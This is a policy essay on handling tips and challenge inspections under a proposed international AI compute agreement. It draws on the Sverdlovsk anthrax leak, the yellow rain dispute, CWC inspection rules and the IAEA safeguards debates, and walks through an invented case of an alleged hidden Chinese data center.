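The city's airport had recorded the wind every three hours, and an archive in Colorado held the data. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first recorded illness on April 4, the wind blew along the strip on only one day, April 2, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of April, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports.

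Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, so it doesn't explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind on one Monday. The dead animals had been the best support for the Soviet account, but they were downwind too. The earliest animal death with a documented diagnosis of anthrax came on April 5, a day after the first human illness.

A Russian official had objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to Compound 19 than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. In that model, the dose along the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometers from the source, but the cloud widened, so the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four.

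The study did not explain why no patient was younger than 24. The team did not interview anyone inside Compound 19, and it could not say what the laboratory had been doing or why the spores escaped. The finding about where the spores came from was still very strong, because the human cases, the animal cases and the weather records came from separate sources and agreed on one line and one day.

### What the Americans got wrong, and what genetics added

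American accounts in the 1980s described an explosion, a release of kilograms of spores and as many as a thousand deaths. The 1994 study estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, so even one kilogram would have been more than a thousand times too high. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) cites local accounts that the leak followed a fault with the air filters during routine maintenance. The Soviet figure of 64 deaths was nearly right.

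Anyone who had tested the charge by looking for a blast or a thousand graves would have rejected it. But its central claim, that anthrax had escaped from the military facility, was true.

Later genetic work identified the bacterium but added little about where it came from. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) placed it in a large group of strains found in Europe and Asia. That was consistent with claims that the Soviet weapons strain, 836, had come from a rodent caught in Kirov in the 1950s.

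A 2016 study by Sahl and colleagues sequenced DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims and compared it with 193 other genomes. The closest relatives were two vaccine strains. The team found no sign of genetic engineering or antibiotic resistance, and concluded that the program had chosen a suitable natural strain and altered it as little as possible. That conclusion is reasonable for people who already know about the leak, but tainted meat would also have contained a natural strain, so the result could not have distinguished a leak from tainted meat. An earlier study had reported several strains in different victims, which would be odd in people infected by the same few animals. The 2016 study found no mixture in its two specimens but could not rule one out in the others.

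### Poisons in the yellow rain

The second charge began with reports from the Hmong, a mountain people of Laos whose fighters the CIA had supported during the Vietnam War. From 1975, Hmong refugees in Thailand described aircraft dropping colored smoke or liquid on their villages, most often an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain as it fell. According to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker 2001), the reports described 260 attacks in Laos and at least 6,500 deaths by the end of 1981. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan.

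American chemists looked for known chemical weapons in the samples and found none. In July 1981 an army toxicologist, Sharon Watson, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins produced by molds that grow on grain. Officials sent leaves and stems from Cambodia to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota. He reported finding three trichothecenes and said such a mixture at such high levels did not occur naturally in the region. On September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced the finding in Berlin and accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins.

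Joseph Rosen, a chemist at Rutgers University, later also found trichothecenes in yellow powder that refugees had given to an ABC News team. In all, laboratories reported the toxins in six environmental samples and in the blood, urine or tissue of 20 people. American intelligence agencies conceded in 1982 that they lacked scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

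That January a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defense laboratory, had put some yellow rain under a microscope and seen mostly pollen. American officials fitted the pollen into their theory by saying that the attackers had added it as a carrier so that victims would breathe in the dried toxin. Watson called the result "a very clever, clever mixture".

Meselson doubted this and brought together botanists and a bee expert, Thomas Seeley. Seeley thought the spots sounded like bee droppings, and a pollen specialist then found that they matched the droppings of local honeybees almost exactly. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them. The spots held up to 20 kinds of pollen from plants common in the region, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf, whereas a factory product would have been more uniform.

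In March 1984 Seeley and Meselson watched swarms of bees in Thailand cover an acre or more with yellow spots in a few minutes, while flying too high to be seen easily. Chinese villagers had been alarmed by the same thing in 1976 and also called it yellow rain.

### Where the toxins came from

Bee droppings explain the spots but not the toxins that Mirocha and Rosen reported. In The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*, Mirocha replied that Meselson's findings were irrelevant because the leaves on which he had found toxins had no yellow spots. Tucker, however, describes the Cambodian leaves as spotted. If Mirocha was right, the American case was also weaker, because the toxins were no longer linked to the yellow liquid.

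Other laboratories could not repeat the results. The US Army's own chemists tested more than 80 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. Porton Down tested about 50 environmental samples and 20 blood and urine samples and found none, even in portions of samples that Mirocha had called positive. French and Swedish laboratories also found none.

Defenders of the yellow rain charge answered that most of the samples that tested negative had been stored for months, and a US Navy researcher showed that the toxins disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. That could explain the negative results, but it also makes it harder to explain how the toxins in Mirocha's leaves survived the journey to Minnesota.

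Meselson suggested that some positive results were laboratory errors and that others came from moldy food. Canadian scientists partly supported him by finding trichothecenes in the blood of five of 270 Thais who had reported no attack. Watson objected that only one of 13 relevant Thai molds had produced the toxins, and in smaller amounts than in the yellow rain samples. The moldy-food theory is therefore less well supported than the bee theory, but the burden of proof was on the accuser, which did not convincingly show either that the toxins were present or that they had no innocent source.

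The testimony was weak too. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin studied the records of 217 interviews and found that only 8% of the people mentioned bloody vomiting and 21% rashes or blisters. Only five described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report. Hmong military leaders had chosen which refugees the Americans met, and the interviewers had asked leading questions. A joint State and Defense Department team questioned some of the same refugees again from 1983 to 1985 and could confirm little or nothing.

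### The UN inquiry and the state of opinion

In December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted by 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to investigate the allegations. Laos and Vietnam refused to let the experts in, so the experts had to rely on interviews with refugees. Both sides could cite their final report of December 1982, which said that they "could not state that these allegations had been proven" but could not disregard circumstantial evidence that someone might have used a toxic chemical.

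*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) notes that Washington was still repeating the charge that year in the president's annual reports on Soviet compliance. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation about Southeast Asia, although in 1991 Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, told senators that the agency's claim about Afghanistan had been false. In 1994 three scientists at an army research center called the inquiry "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation".

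Most scientists who have written about the case now reject the toxin charge, but some analysts disagree. In *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, first printed in 2007, Katz and Singer (2016) reexamined a large body of declassified evidence. They concluded that it strongly, though not definitively, supports the use of some chemical or biological weapon.

This is a broader claim than Haig's, and it could be true even if he was wrong. Tucker points out that Vietnamese and Laotian forces might have used tear gas or some unidentified irritant, which could have killed the very young and the very old. The accusation was that attacks took place, that the weapon was a mold toxin, and that Moscow supplied it. American officials put the toxin at the center, so a failure to confirm it could easily discredit the other two claims. The argument over bees also drew attention away from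 whether anyone had attacked the Hmong at all.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended speaking out early, arguing that waiting for scientific proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. That is a fair argument for raising a concern and demanding access, but a much weaker one for publicly naming a toxin and its supplier based on one laboratory's results.

### Why one vindicated charge is a poor guide

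An analyst in the mid-1980s would have found the two charges hard to tell apart. In both, the United States accused the Soviet Union on the basis of secret intelligence, and the accused governments kept investigators out. Someone who knew only the Sverdlovsk case might conclude that a government is guilty if it blocks an inquiry and offers a natural explanation, and that scientists who believe it are naive. The yellow rain case had all of those signs too.

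The Soviet Union explained itself more convincingly over Sverdlovsk, where the charge was true, than over yellow rain, where it was probably innocent of the toxin charge. Its detailed account of Sverdlovsk persuaded experts. On yellow rain, it claimed that American herbicides had turned Vietnam into a breeding ground for toxic mold, whose spores then drifted into Laos and Cambodia. Scientists found this far-fetched, and it only increased suspicion.

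To judge which signs of guilt are useful, an inspectorate needs a collection of failed charges as well as successful ones, because a sign equally common in both has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help tell them apart. Sverdlovsk and yellow rain are too few cases to measure these ratios, but they do show that some popular signs are unreliable.

| | Sverdlovsk | Yellow rain |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Tissue and notes kept by local pathologists, who did not work for the accuser | Leaves, powder and blood, mostly from refugees, with no secure record of who had handled them |
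| Repeat tests | Several later studies found anthrax DNA in the tissue | Army, British, French and Swedish laboratories could not confirm the toxins |
| Access | Homes, graves, relatives and survivors, but only after 13 years | Refugees in Thailand, but not the sites of the alleged attacks |
| Test of the rival explanation | The meat account could not explain why the cases lay along one day's wind | Bee droppings matched the spots, and researchers watched the bees produce them |

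The Sverdlovsk investigators succeeded partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed, which no inspectorate can plan for. Investigators could have handled the yellow rain evidence better without such luck, by dividing each sample between laboratories before announcing a result and by testing far more people who had reported no attack. Mirocha analyzed more than 250 comparison samples, but the public saw the results of only a small fraction.

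In lessons from 2008, reprinted in the Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain*, Meselson and the British scholar Julian Perry Robinson call for cross-checked interviews without leading questions, confirmation by an independent laboratory, and open criticism of every hypothesis. *Epidemic field investigation as applied to allegations of chemical, biological, or toxin warfare* recommends that investigators follow the same steps as in any other epidemic, which normally begin with confirming that there is an outbreak and defining what counts as a case. The early American interviewers took both for granted.

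### Russia's charge about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Washington and Kyiv said the laboratories did ordinary public-health research, funded by an American program created to secure dangerous material left over from the Soviet Union. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

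Russia followed the convention's procedure. At its request, member states held a formal consultative meeting in Geneva in August and September that ended without agreement. In October it complained to the Security Council, the first such complaint any state had made under the convention, and proposed a commission of the Council's 15 members. On November 2 only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

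Russia won little support in the vote, which produced no new evidence about the laboratories. A commission of governments that included the accuser, the accused's main supporter and their allies would hardly have been neutral anyway. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack, but not a charge about research. An AI agreement that sent disputes straight to a political council would also leave them without a neutral investigation.

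### A charge about what a known data center is running

The closest equivalent in AI is a tip about a site that the accused has already declared. Suppose Washington says a Chinese data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents has spent four months on an undeclared run of 10^27 operations, and Beijing says the machines have been answering customers' questions. Satellite images would add almost nothing, because both sides agree on the building and the chips.

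Inspectors should look for evidence that fits one account but not the other, as the wind direction did at Sverdlovsk. A site that answers customers' requests sends data out of the building continually, and its workload usually rises and falls with the customers' day. A training run keeps most of its traffic between the machines inside, puts a steadier load on them for weeks, and periodically saves large copies of the unfinished system.

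None of these signs is decisive. An operator can fill the quiet hours with other work, and some modern training methods have a system generate huge numbers of answers to its own exercises. This looks much like serving customers, except that the answers stay inside the facility.

The most useful records may be those that others keep for another purpose. The KGB took the hospital files but not the airport's weather data, which was already in an American archive. For a data center, the equivalents are the electricity company's meter readings and the telecoms provider's totals for outgoing traffic. A government could pressure both companies to alter these records, so the inspectorate should collect copies for every declared site each month, on a fixed schedule like the one for its satellite images.

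The inspectorate would also have to act faster than the Sverdlovsk team. Preserved tissue still yielded anthrax DNA decades after the outbreak, but a computer log may last only until the operator needs the storage space. The reference agreement already requires operators to keep records that show tampering, and it should also specify how long they must keep them.

Before relying on a test, the inspectorate should try it on declared sites whose work it knows. That would show how often the test mistakes serving customers for training a model, as the Canadian blood samples showed how often the toxins turn up in people who had reported no attack. When a real tip arrives, two teams could separately analyze the same mix of records from the accused site and others, without knowing which site the accuser had named.

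Besides an address and a date, the accuser should have to state its central claim in writing, namely that the site carried out a run above the threshold. That claim may still be true if the tip names the wrong chip model or company, just as the central claim about Sverdlovsk was true despite errors in the details. If inspectors find no such run and the accuser then says the operator disguised it as customer service, the inspectorate should treat that as a new charge and ask what evidence would count against it.

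## Handling a tip step by step

An inspectorate should settle how it handles tips before the first one arrives, or the accuser and the accused will argue about the procedure as well as the site. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) says national agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret cheating, while international bodies have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove the charge. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues divides the work similarly. An office receives what governments send, and a council asks for more information, proposes a challenge inspection or drops the matter. The draft does not explain how to weigh a tip. Weighing one takes about eight steps.

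| Step | Main choice | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Record the claim | Insist on a precise charge or accept a vague lead | The charge changes after the evidence comes in |
| Grade the source | Ask for the evidence or only for the kind of source | Nearly every tip gets the same grade |
| Trace other sources | Count reports or count where they began | Separate reports contain the same small mistake |
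| List innocent explanations | Do it before or after seeing the evidence | Visits keep finding uses that nobody had listed |
| Ask the accused | Ask well before a visit or at the same time | Truck traffic or power use changes soon after the question |
| Decide on a visit | Go early on weak evidence or wait for more | Early visits find only ordinary businesses, or late ones find stripped halls |
| Report | Give a verdict or a probability | Findings rated 75% likely are right much more or less often than that |
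| Follow up a false charge | Punish it or only record it | Tips dry up, including true ones |

Suppose Washington reports in June that a closed paper mill in inland China holds an undeclared data center drawing 30 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 H100-equivalents. The case and its probabilities are invented.

### Writing down a charge that inspectors could refute

The secretariat first asks Washington to agree on a claim that inspectors could refute, such as "On June 1 this building held at least 20,000 H100-equivalents that China had not declared." A claim like "China is hiding AI activity in the region" is too vague to refute.

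The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* is a useful model. A state that requests an inspection must name the rule it thinks the other state has broken, describe the suspected breach and supply the information behind its concern. It must also mark the site on a diagram, if possible to the nearest second of latitude and longitude (about 30 meters).

Requiring this much detail would shut out some honest sources, such as an informant who knows only that a convoy of servers went to a certain town. The secretariat could record such a tip as a lead, which its analysts may pursue but which cannot trigger a visit. An accuser that later adds an address should have to submit a new charge, so that it cannot adjust the old one to fit what the analysts have found.

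### Asking how the accuser knows

The secretariat wants to see Washington's evidence, but Washington may refuse to share it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China.

A less demanding option is to ask what kind of source the tip came from, when the source learned the information and how many people passed it on. Washington might answer that an employee of a supplier saw servers arrive at the mill in May. That would let the secretariat tell an eyewitness account from a rumor, though it would have to take the answer on trust.

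Many NATO intelligence services grade a report twice, with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for how believable the information is, because a reliable source can pass on false information. Analysts tend to give matching grades, so the secretariat could have one analyst grade the accuser's record and another grade the claim without knowing who made it.

Washington would start with a reliability grade of F, meaning "cannot be judged", because there are almost no confirmed American detections of Chinese AI sites. The analysts settle on a likelihood ratio of 3 for the tip, which raises a prior of 5% to a posterior of about 14%.

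### Counting where reports began

The secretariat then buys a satellite image, which shows a row of large cooling units beside the mill. The analysts think an image would show such units in 80% of cases if the charge were true and in 20% if it were false, a ratio of 4. The probability that the charge is true rises to about 39%.

Next, a Taiwanese server maker reports that it shipped about 3,700 eight-chip servers to the company that owns the mill. The analysts expect a record like this in 75% of true cases and 15% of false ones, a ratio of 5, which raises the probability to about 76%.

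Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something that the earlier ones did not. If the image came from Washington, and Washington had already used it in deciding to make the charge, its value is already part of the tip's ratio of 3 and should not be counted again.

| Where the evidence came from | After the tip | After the image | After the supply records |
|---|---|---|---|
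| Image and records both independent of Washington | 14% | 39% | 76% |
| Image from Washington, records independent | 14% | 14% | 44% |
| Image and records both from Washington | 14% | 14% | 14% |

One borrowed photograph changes the charge from probably true to probably false. The middle row may give the photograph slightly too little weight, because analysts could notice something in it that Washington had missed. If that justified a ratio of 1.5, the final figure would be 54%.

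The secretariat has to know how the accuser found a site before it can decide how much weight to give a second source, such as a satellite image it buys itself. If Washington picked out the mill because its cooling units looked suspicious from orbit, any later image will show the same units. The new image proves that Washington did not forge the old one, but it is almost no evidence about what is inside the mill. If Washington instead learned of the mill from an employee who never mentioned cooling, the image is a real test of the tip.

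Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one report comes back through several channels and looks like several reports. In the case of the forged Niger documents, for example, American agencies first received the story of Iraq's uranium purchase in reports from a foreign intelligence service, beginning in October 2001. The documents reached them a year later and seemed to support those reports, but the reports had drawn on the same forgeries.

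An ally's report may also repeat the accuser's, and the ally may be unable to say so. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence-sharing arrangements commonly forbid a service from passing on what it has received without the supplier's permission. The secretariat could ask a narrower question, such as "Did any of this come from a state that has already reported the site to us?" A yes or no would reveal little about the source. The draft treaty creates a similar risk, because governments that receive all the technical body's data could send some of it back as a new tip.

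To avoid counting one source twice, the inspectorate can record the earliest known origin of each item and count the origins. Shared mistakes are a good warning sign. If American and British reports misspell the mill owner's name in the same way, they probably have the same source.

### Looking for innocent explanations and asking the accused

Analysts should list the innocent explanations before studying the evidence, because afterwards they will tend to think only of those it already excludes. Koopmanschap and Barten name chemical plants and chip factories among the businesses whose power use barely changes from day to night, besides the smelters, paper mills and cold stores already mentioned. They also report that a single cryptocurrency mine can use up to 500 megawatts.

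Two ordinary explanations are also possible. China may have declared the site under a different address or company name, which the secretariat can check in its own database. Or the mill may be a data center with no AI chips, which would need the same cooling, but the agreement would not cover it.

China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, so the owner of an illegal mine would hide it from Beijing as well as from Washington, and might bribe local officials to call it something else. A secret site full of computers could therefore be a mine that doesn't violate the agreement.

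The secretariat then has to decide when to ask Beijing for an explanation. Asking early takes little effort and may settle the matter. Baker and colleagues recommend a request for clarification as the mildest response to ambiguous evidence, and cite arms control research that found permanent consultative commissions useful for this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state has ten days to answer such a request and must explain how its answer resolves the doubt.

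Ten days is also enough time to hide most of the evidence. The ten pairs of technicians in the refrigerated warehouse example could remove 320 servers a day. In ten days they could remove 3,200 of the roughly 3,700 at the mill, and a larger crew could remove them all.

The secretariat could give less warning by asking about the mill and nine other buildings in one request, as it might when consulting other governments. It could also wait to ask until it gives notice of a visit. If it asks earlier, it should order images for the days before and after the question, because a sudden line of trucks would be better evidence than most written replies.

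Suppose Beijing replies that the mill still makes paper. The images show no deliveries of pulp, so the reply is wrong, but the analysts should only slightly raise their estimate of the chance that the mill hides an AI cluster. Beijing may be repeating what a local official told it, and the owner of an illegal mine would have told the same lie.

### Deciding on a visit

A needless visit has a cost, which might include exposed secrets, a stopped factory and a host less willing to admit the next team. A missed violation has a cost too. Call these *C* and *M*, and let *p* be the probability of a violation. If a visit would always find a violation, it is worth making when

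p × M > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + M). If missing a violation is nine times as bad as making a needless visit, the threshold is 10%. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33%.

At a probability of 14%, the tip alone would justify a visit under the first assumption but not the second. The independent image raises the probability to 39%, which is enough under both, so it is worth waiting a day or two for the image. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 tips like this one.

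| When inspectors go | Visits | Hidden sites found | Hidden sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every tip | 1,000 | 136 | 0 |
| Only if the image supports the tip | 282 | 109 | 27 |
| Only if the image and supply records both support it | 108 | 82 | 54 |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. If the secretariat used all 20 on tips alone, it would find about three hidden sites. If it went only where an image supported the tip, it would find about eight. The limit is therefore a reason to gather more evidence before each visit, provided the evidence arrives quickly.

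Governments will disagree about *C* and *M*, since a needless visit mostly harms the accused and a missed violation mostly harms the accuser. They are more likely to agree on a threshold before they know which of them will be accused.

The council's voting rule can matter more than the threshold, whoever its members are. The draft treaty requires consensus before an inspection can start. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and the accuser and the accused cannot vote. The council may stop only a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. A rule like this suits tips better, because it would block absurd cases but still allow a visit when the case is weak.

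### What inspectors would need on the day

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, if applied to AI, would let a cheating state do a good deal before inspectors got inside. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands in the country, but it then has up to 108 hours to open the site, for a total of five days. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The inspectors take over the recording when they reach the perimeter, which can be a day later.

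Chemical weapons inspectors may check trucks leaving a site, though the accused can limit what they see. They may not search people or private cars. That loophole matters more for AI, because a large car could carry a server or two. Under the draft treaty, the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving in the meantime.

The convention also lets the accused cover its computers and log them off. In a chemical plant this protects business secrets without hindering the inspection much, but in a data center the computers are the evidence. An AI agreement would have to guarantee inspectors the right to count the chips and read their model numbers, even if the accused could hide its software and data.

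The convention bars nationals of the accuser and the accused from the inspection team. The accuser may propose an observer, and if the accused refuses, the final report must record the refusal. This is better than the draft treaty's rule that both sides approve the inspectors, because it removes the accuser's best chance of learning secrets.

### Hiding a tip among routine visits

When a formal request is made, the accused learns that somebody has made a charge and, under the convention, also receives the information behind it. Sharing that information makes the accuser answerable, but it may expose the supplier's employee who saw the servers.

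The secretariat could instead use the inspection lottery already described. Baker and colleagues suggest raising the rate of random checks around a suspicious organization or site. The secretariat could give the mill ten times the usual chance of selection, so that even the inspectors could not be sure why it was chosen.

Routine visits can disguise visits prompted by tips only if the two look alike. If a lottery visit brings four inspectors and a visit prompted by a tip brings twenty with a truckload of instruments, operators will soon notice. The secretariat could test the disguise by asking some operators afterwards whether they thought somebody had reported them. If they guessed right much more often than chance, the disguise would have failed.

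It also takes time. With 20 lottery visits a year, one takes place about every 18 days, and the mill might not be picked in the next several draws. An informant's safety may be worth that delay if the forbidden run would take a year, but not if it would take a week.

### When a finding comes too late

At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, the mill's 30,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^24 operations in about nine hours. They would reach 10^25, the ceiling in another proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, in about four days, and 10^27 in about 13 months.

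If the secretariat takes the steps one after another, with two days for an image, three weeks for supply records, ten days for China's reply and five days to get inside, the process takes 38 days. Inspectors would have a good chance of arriving during the run if the ceiling were 10^27, but with a ceiling of 10^25, the mill could finish nine forbidden runs before they arrived.

Finding the servers then would not undo the violation, because a trained system is a file that can be copied. A system with a trillion internal numbers, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Nobody could verify that the owner had deleted every copy. A late finding can still justify a penalty and discourage the next violation, but it cannot give the other side the warning that the reference agreement promises.

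The secretariat can save time by taking several steps at once. It could order the image and request the supply records on the first day, then notify Beijing of a visit as soon as the image came back. The records would arrive too late to inform the decision to visit, but in time for the finding. If the accused has to open the site within 24 hours, this cuts the wait to three or four days, but that is still too slow for a ceiling of 10^25 or below.

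For extreme cases, Baker and colleagues propose a precautionary pause, in which the accused switches off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. The economic cost could be very high, and a pause at declared data centers would not affect the mill, which China says is not a data center. Baker and colleagues also mention treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would help more here, since the secretariat could report a refusal the day it happened.

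### Reporting what inspectors found

Suppose the inspectors enter the mill and find about 8,500 cryptocurrency-mining machines, which together would draw about 30 megawatts. The electricity company's records show a steady load for the past two years, with no gap in which somebody could have swapped the machines. If a guilty operator could stage this in 2% of cases, the probability that the accusation was true falls from 76% to about 6%.

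The secretariat should publish its estimate as a number. An announcement that it had found no violation would be easy to understand, but it would hide the difference between 6% and 40%. Words like "likely" are little better, because American intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%, while the UN's climate panel uses it for 66% or more. The secretariat should also publish the prior and the ratios, so that a government with a different prior can redo the calculation.

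The inspection report should separate what inspectors saw from what analysts inferred, because a number can make a guess look like a measurement. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the final report to give the facts and to assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. An AI inspection report should do the same, because "no chips found" means much less if the accused kept one hall locked.

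The secretariat should report on each part of the accusation separately. Here it would say that the mill held mining machines and almost certainly no AI chips, and that the records of 3,700 servers remain unexplained.

### What to do about a false charge

The charge was false, and the secretariat now has to decide whether Washington made a mistake or lied. If Washington had deposited its evidence under seal, the panel would open it. If the panel found an honest report from an employee who saw server crates at the owner's depot and assumed they were going to the mill, the secretariat would record a false alarm in Washington's file and impose no penalty.

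The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for worse cases. States must refrain from unfounded inspection requests, and after an inspection the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one. A finding of abuse could lead to the fine mentioned earlier. The nuclear test-ban treaty would go further and let its council suspend a state's right to request inspections, but it is not in force.

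Nobody has ever tested the convention's rules. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. This is weak evidence that the rules deter false accusations, because states have not requested inspections even when they had serious suspicions. The United States, for example, has publicly accused Iran of breaking the convention without requesting one.

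In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

States probably hold back for reasons other than the possible fine. They may fear exposing a source, inviting a challenge in return, or clearing a guilty state because inspectors arrived too late. They have also been able to ask for less formal missions instead. The OPCW says members have done so and that its staff have carried out such work in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain. The lack of requests alone does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

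It does suggest that too few requests are a bigger risk for an AI agreement than too many. Heavy penalties for false charges would address an excess of requests, a problem the convention has never had. A milder rule would lower the weight of an accuser's next tip after any false charge, and suspend the accuser's right to demand visits only after proof that it lied.

States also neglect procedures that go unused. The OPCW reported that by May 2025, 51 of its 193 member states had not named the airports or border crossings where inspectors could enter, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies that inspectors could use. An AI inspectorate could prevent this by requiring each side to host at least one practice challenge a year, which would also make a real challenge look less like a hostile act.

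The paper mill was a false alarm, but the owner still has to account for 3,700 AI servers. The secretariat should open a new case about the company and start again at the first step, with a new written charge and a prior that does not count Washington's original tip a second time.

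## Answering the charge that an inspectorate serves Western intelligence

A finding like the one about the paper mill is useful only if other governments accept it. Many would distrust a body that acted on American tips, and the IAEA has faced the same distrust for decades. The most persistent complaints come from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states. NTI traces the movement to leaders who wanted to avoid siding with either superpower in the Cold War.

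### What the movement asks for

In June 2020, Azerbaijan addressed the IAEA's board as chair of the Non-Aligned Movement. In the *Statement delivered by the Delegation of the Republic of Azerbaijan* (2020), the movement asked any state that suspected another to bring its concerns to the agency with supporting evidence. It wanted the agency's annual report on inspections to include the views of the states concerned. It also asked the agency to prevent leaks and to help developing countries build laboratories that could analyse the agency's samples.

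Three months later, in another *Statement delivered by the Delegation of the Republic of Azerbaijan* (2020), the movement discussed the reactor that Israel had bombed in Syria in 2007. It said the bombing and some members' delay in sharing what they knew had severely hampered the agency's work. It asked governments with relevant information, including Israel, to give it to the agency and let the agency show it to Syria.

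The Non-Aligned Movement submitted two papers to a nuclear treaty meeting in 2025. *Safeguards* (2025) argues that the agency's inspectors must be the first to report any breach, which would rule out a finding based only on a government's intelligence. *Verification* (2025) asks the nuclear-armed states to accept full inspections of their own plants.

None of these documents accuses the IAEA's staff of working for the West. In May 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement expressed "full confidence in the impartiality and professionalism of the IAEA" (*Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). Its main complaint is about governments that pressure the agency.

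Some members go much further. Hibbs reports that in late 2012 Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the board that Western countries wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" to look into developing countries' national security. Two months earlier, according to the Kuwaiti news agency KUNA, he had read out the movement's own statement, which praised the secretariat's impartiality. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that American officials had shown reporters drafts from a 2008 meeting in which other members had deleted wording that Iran wanted. An inspectorate should therefore not assume that an accused state speaks for the whole movement.

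### The dispute over state-level safeguards

Until the early 2010s, IAEA inspectors mostly followed a checklist that prescribed the same inspections for the same kind of plant in every country. Analysts now study a country's whole nuclear program and write an inspection plan for it, an approach the agency calls the state-level concept. They consider how the state could obtain material for a bomb and six facts about the state, such as its technical abilities and how well it cooperates.

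Tailoring inspections to each country can save effort. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood gives an example from her years as an IAEA lawyer. If the agency is confident that a country has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, it can inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times.

But tailoring a plan takes judgment, and some governments wondered whose information would shape it. The agency had used the phrase "information-driven safeguards", which Russian diplomats changed to "intelligence-driven". Mayhew (2021), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, points out that the board had found Syria in breach in 2011 based largely on American intelligence, so the critics had a recent case in mind.

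Members first challenged the concept openly at a board meeting in June 2012. That September, Russia accused the secretariat of taking decisions "behind closed doors", and the IAEA's general conference asked for an explanation. The director general, Yukiya Amano, responded with an 11-page report, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Rockwood describes the reaction as vitriolic.

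Some of the objections came from states that were not under suspicion. According to the IAEA's (2013) official record of one committee meeting, the Swiss delegate thought it premature to encourage the agency to apply the approach to every state. Argentina's delegate said the approach applied only to states under "integrated safeguards", where the agency had already concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. South Africa's delegate asked for a fuller document that addressed members' concerns.

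The secretariat held six technical meetings in the first seven months of 2014. In August it issued a much longer answer, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The secretariat promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, and said that the list of six factors was complete. It described information from other governments, organizations and individuals as "a very small part" of what it used, and said it had found some of that information not credible. It also said that it always contacted the state concerned first when following up such information.

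The agency reports receiving around 700,000 entries a year in states' own accounts of their nuclear material, which supports the claim about quantity. But that claim was a weak answer to the critics, because a single intelligence report, unlike most accounting entries, can decide which building inspectors ask to enter. Mayhew quotes Amano as acknowledging in 2019 that such information could play an important role in identifying issues.

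The dispute changed how the secretariat consulted members more than how it worked. A resolution in September 2014 called for a state to agree to practical arrangements before inspectors used new measures on its territory. The secretariat also explained the vague factor of "cooperation" by things it could time or count, such as whether reports arrived late or inspectors received visas. It kept the right to use intelligence and to decide what was credible. By the end of 2019 it had written plans for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements.

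Russia welcomed the assurances but wanted stricter rules on the use of intelligence. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, said the secretariat should disclose where outside information came from and defend it in an open board discussion. He wanted the secretariat to use only information that others had provided officially and openly. He also warned that intelligence services might use the inspectors to check their own reports.

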